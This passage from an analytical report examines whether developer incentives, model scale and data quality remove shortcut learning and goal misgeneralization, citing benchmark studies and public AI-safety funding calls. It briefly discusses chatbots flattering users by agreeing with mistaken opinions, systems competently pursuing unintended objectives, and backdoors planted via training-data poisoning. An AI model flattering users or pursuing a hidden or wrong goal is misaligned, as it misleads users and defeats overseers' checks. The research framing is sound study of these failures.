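The optimistic argument starts from developers' incentives to fix failures. A hospital will complain if the pneumonia classifier it bought fails on its own scans, and a competitor can offer a better one. Chatbot users also publicize mistakes for free. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) took simple errors that people had posted on X and Reddit after new models came out and wrote new questions of the same kinds, such as how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong in May or June 2026 and at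 least three of four people got it right.

Within about half a year, newer models got nearly all of the 544 questions right. By November, the five best answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Individual people, working without tools, had answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly (the rest are variants). The way the questions were selected exaggerates the improvement, because a question qualified if a single model failed it once in four attempts, and other models may have been able to answer it easily all along.

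The same models look less reliable on a stricter measure. The questions come in 136 families of four closely related versions, and each model answered every version six times. If c of the six answers to one version are correct, the chance that four answers drawn at random are all correct is

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. Multiplying this chance across the four versions gives the family's score. Suppose a model answers three versions correctly every time and the fourth version five times out of six. It has 23 of 24 answers right, or 96%, but its score for the family is 5/15, or 33%. On this measure the top five models averaged 85.8%.

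Part of that drop is arithmetic, since sixteen correct answers in a row are less likely than one. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try. If its errors were independent, it would get sixteen answers in a row right 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It scored 92.4% because most of its errors were on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. This is fairly good news for a company, since a repeatable error is easier to find and fix than an occasional one.

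Few of the errors look like shortcuts. Kelly and colleagues used a language model to classify the wrong answers from all 18 models they tested, and it attributed 73% to visual perception. In 8% of the wrong answers, or about 0.8% of all answers, the tested model had answered the familiar version of a question whose details had changed, or had accepted a false premise. But in most of the questions, no familiar answer conflicts with the correct one, so this figure doesn't show how often models give the familiar answer when there is a conflict.

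### Whether scale removes shortcuts

Other researchers have created such conflicts deliberately, mostly with vision-language models, which take both images and text. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) showed five models slightly altered pictures of familiar things, such as a chicken with three legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes. The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, they averaged 17% accuracy when asked to count, and 76% of their answers matched what is usually true. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the background was part of the cue.

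Those models date from early 2025. Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on somewhat newer models in *Seeing What Is Actually There*. GPT-5 fell from 78.3% on ordinary images to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7% to 46.6%. This test was harder because the prompts drew attention to the usual fact before asking the question. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) paired scientific figures with misleading captions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.89 for resisting the caption, while Phi-4 Multimodal repeated it in 95% of cases.

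These tests differ too much to establish a trend, but they suggest that the strongest models of 2026 resist misleading cues much better than weak ones. They don't show why, because newer models differ from older ones in size, training data and much else.

In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) separated some of these influences by comparing 194 public models that match pictures to captions. They used ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 kinds of object, along with CelebA and UrbanCars. The task in UrbanCars is to classify a car as a city type or a country type. Each picture has two spurious cues, the background and a nearby object such as a traffic light or a cow. The combinations of car type, background and object make eight groups.

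The table gives rank correlations across the models. A value of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| | ImageNet, overall accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Model size stopped predicting worst-group accuracy when there were two shortcut cues. Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, which has two such cues, its worst-group accuracy was higher in 12 comparisons and lower in 13, with an average loss of 4.2 points.

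Both more data and better data improved results. Models trained on a curated set of about 2 billion examples averaged 78.7% accuracy on the worst group of UrbanCars, compared with 54.1% for models trained on an unfiltered set of 2.5 billion. The two sets of models also differed in design, but curated data also did better in comparisons that held the design constant. Two models that both scored about 83% on ImageNet had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%, so a buyer who looked only at overall accuracy could easily choose the worse one.

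The largest of these models has 3.6 billion parameters, and none of them reasons before answering, so the study can't show what happens in the largest systems of late 2026. Still, it makes the optimistic claim that larger models lose their shortcuts seem weaker than the claim that varied, well-chosen data remove them. The claim about data also fits the results from CoinRun and Waterbirds.

Longer reasoning has had mixed effects. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict grades from several features, some of them spurious. Without examples, some models moved from sensible assumptions to spurious features as they reasoned longer, but a few worked examples largely corrected this. On an easy counting task with irrelevant mathematics added to the prompt, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. Kelly and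 colleagues found the opposite with newer models and different tasks. More reasoning raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on whole families from 63.1% to 80.5%, but by only 3.1 points on the purely visual ones.

### Failures that cost a company nothing

If a system's proxy goal leads to the intended behaviour in every ordinary use, no customer complains and the company has no commercial reason to look for a problem. The loss comes only when circumstances change, and it may be larger if the system is more capable.

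The optimistic argument can still hold when failures are rare. If the two goals lead to different behavior in one task in a million, a test of 10,000 typical tasks has only a 1% chance of including such a case. But a product that handles a million tasks a day will fail about once a day, and someone will probably report it eventually. User reports are a good way to find rare failures that are scattered and noticeable and that each do little harm.

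User reports work badly if many failures happen at once. A scheduling assistant that always books restaurants may please its users for years, until a pandemic makes every copy of it wrong in the same week. Reports also come too late if the first failure does serious damage. And users may not report a failure at all if they like the result, as when a chatbot agrees with their mistaken opinion.

Worst-group accuracy covers only groups that someone has listed and sampled, so it doesn't solve this problem. If the Waterbirds test set had no birds on unusual backgrounds, a rule based only on the background would have a worst-group accuracy of 100%.

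Competition between companies may not help much either, because their models can share a weakness. In one family of spatial questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models, from three rival companies, failed the same version, and 78 of the 108 answers to it were wrong. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers out of 324, so a test with only one of those three would have mostly missed the problem. These mistakes involved no wrong goals, but a wrong goal could be just as easy to miss.

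Removing a shortcut can also make a product worse on ordinary tasks. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, collected 124 kinds of spurious cue from questions about photographs that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. One was an umbrella that suggests rain on a sunny day. All 15 models they tested did worse than random guessing on the original photographs. They then fine-tuned a small model on synthetic pictures of some of these cues, and its accuracy on cues it had not trained on rose from 35.2% to 78.4%. This suggests that a model can learn to ignore misleading cues in general, but the fine-tuned model's overall performance fell by 14%. A company whose customers rarely meet the misleading cases would lose more from this fine-tuning than it gained.

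### Benchmarks that improve with capability

If ordinary progress fixes a safety problem, scores on benchmarks for it should rise with general capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested this on many safety benchmarks and found that scores on around half were closely correlated with capability, including those for alignment, truthfulness and robustness to fixed sets of adversarial inputs. The correlation was relatively low for bias, calibration and robustness to attacks that adapt to the model. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy and the risk of helping to make weapons.

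The paper treats the high correlations as a warning that these benchmarks mostly measure capability, so companies could present capability gains as progress on safety. The correlations could also mean that greater capability brings safety with it, and they don't by themselves show which reading is right. The paper also concludes that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide for safety research and that empirical measurement should replace it. That goes further than its evidence, because the correlations can't cover failures that no benchmark elicits.

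Later results also indicate that robustness to misleading cues doesn't simply increase with capability. On UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was near zero. In the study of scientific figures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.91 for resisting questions with false premises and GPT-5.2 scored 0.81, and the researchers concluded that this resistance is more than a by-product of general ability.

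### What public funders paid for

The clearest attempt to combine the two fields in one funding programme was the US National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), which offered $20 million over two years in partnership with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Its list of undesirable behaviours includes prediction errors, crashes and "competently achieving unintended objectives", the last of which is close to a definition of goal misgeneralization. Open Philanthropy gave $5 million under its programme on risks from advanced AI.

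The call excluded projects that would improve safety mainly by improving standard performance, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. It therefore left industry to make the kind of progress that the optimistic argument relies on. Applicants also had to state which assumptions about the environment their system's safety depended on. This is good practice, but the resulting guarantee doesn't cover changes that nobody thought to include.

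In the first round, NSF awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects, most of them about robots, vehicles, power systems or reinforcement learning with safety constraints. Two came closer to alignment. Researchers at Harvard sought mathematical assurance that generative AI won't stray from its intended behaviour, and researchers at UCLA and the University of Illinois proposed to verify constraints on what models generate, partly to align them with human values. None of the short project summaries mentions a system that competently pursues the wrong objective, although NSF had named that failure in its call for proposals.

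More recent public funding calls have tended to cover one side of the subject. The UK's Alignment Project, which opened in 2025, defines its subject as AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and remains under human control. Its call, AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, invited researchers from fields that may never have considered the topic, which would include people who work on shortcuts. AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announces the project's first 60 grants and puts total funding at £27 million. A European Union call that ran from March to September 2026 had €21.2 million for four or five projects. RVO's *Enhancing the Security, Privacy and Robustness of AI Models and Systems (SecureAI)*, a page from the Dutch enterprise agency, describes the call's subject as resistance to attacks, including adversarial inputs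 and poisoned training data, whereas NSF had ruled out work on adversaries.

### Work that serves both fields

Some of this research would be useful for either kind of failure. A Princeton project in the NSF programme is developing a supervisor that monitors a robot and intervenes when its actions become unsafe. It doesn't have to distinguish a robot that has misjudged a distance from one that is competently heading for the wrong place, as long as its designers can specify what "unsafe" means.

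A University of Virginia project searches for rare but realistic situations in which self-driving software fails, then improves the software to prevent those failures from recurring. The search resembles the adversary in minimax regret training, and could find wrong goals as well as lost skill, depending on how it scores a drive. If it counts only collisions, for example, it will miss a car that drives well but goes to the wrong address.

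Methods that search for unknown shortcuts also serve both purposes. Most look for groups of examples on which a model does badly at a given classification task. *SPELUNKA* (2026) tries to find spurious associations in vision-language models without specifying a task, so nobody has to guess where the model will fail. By contrast, *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) combines a model's answers to several edited versions of an input, each with a different value of the shortcut. This substantially reduces reliance on the shortcut without retraining, which is useful to a company that uses someone else's model. But the user has to know the shortcut and its possible values beforehand, which is rarely possible with a wrong goal that has never caused trouble.

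Detecting unusual inputs, the subject of a University of Wisconsin project, probably helps reliability more than alignment. It can warn a hospital that a scan looks unlike the training data, but in CoinRun, a detector of unusual screens helped only slightly.

Research on attacks may be more relevant to alignment than its framing suggests. The European call includes backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker trains a model to show only in response to a trigger. A method that could find a backdoor when the trigger is unknown might also find a wrong goal that nobody planted and that appears only in rare conditions. It might not, though, because attackers usually choose a simple trigger, such as a particular phrase, and the conditions that bring out a wrong goal may be much harder to describe.
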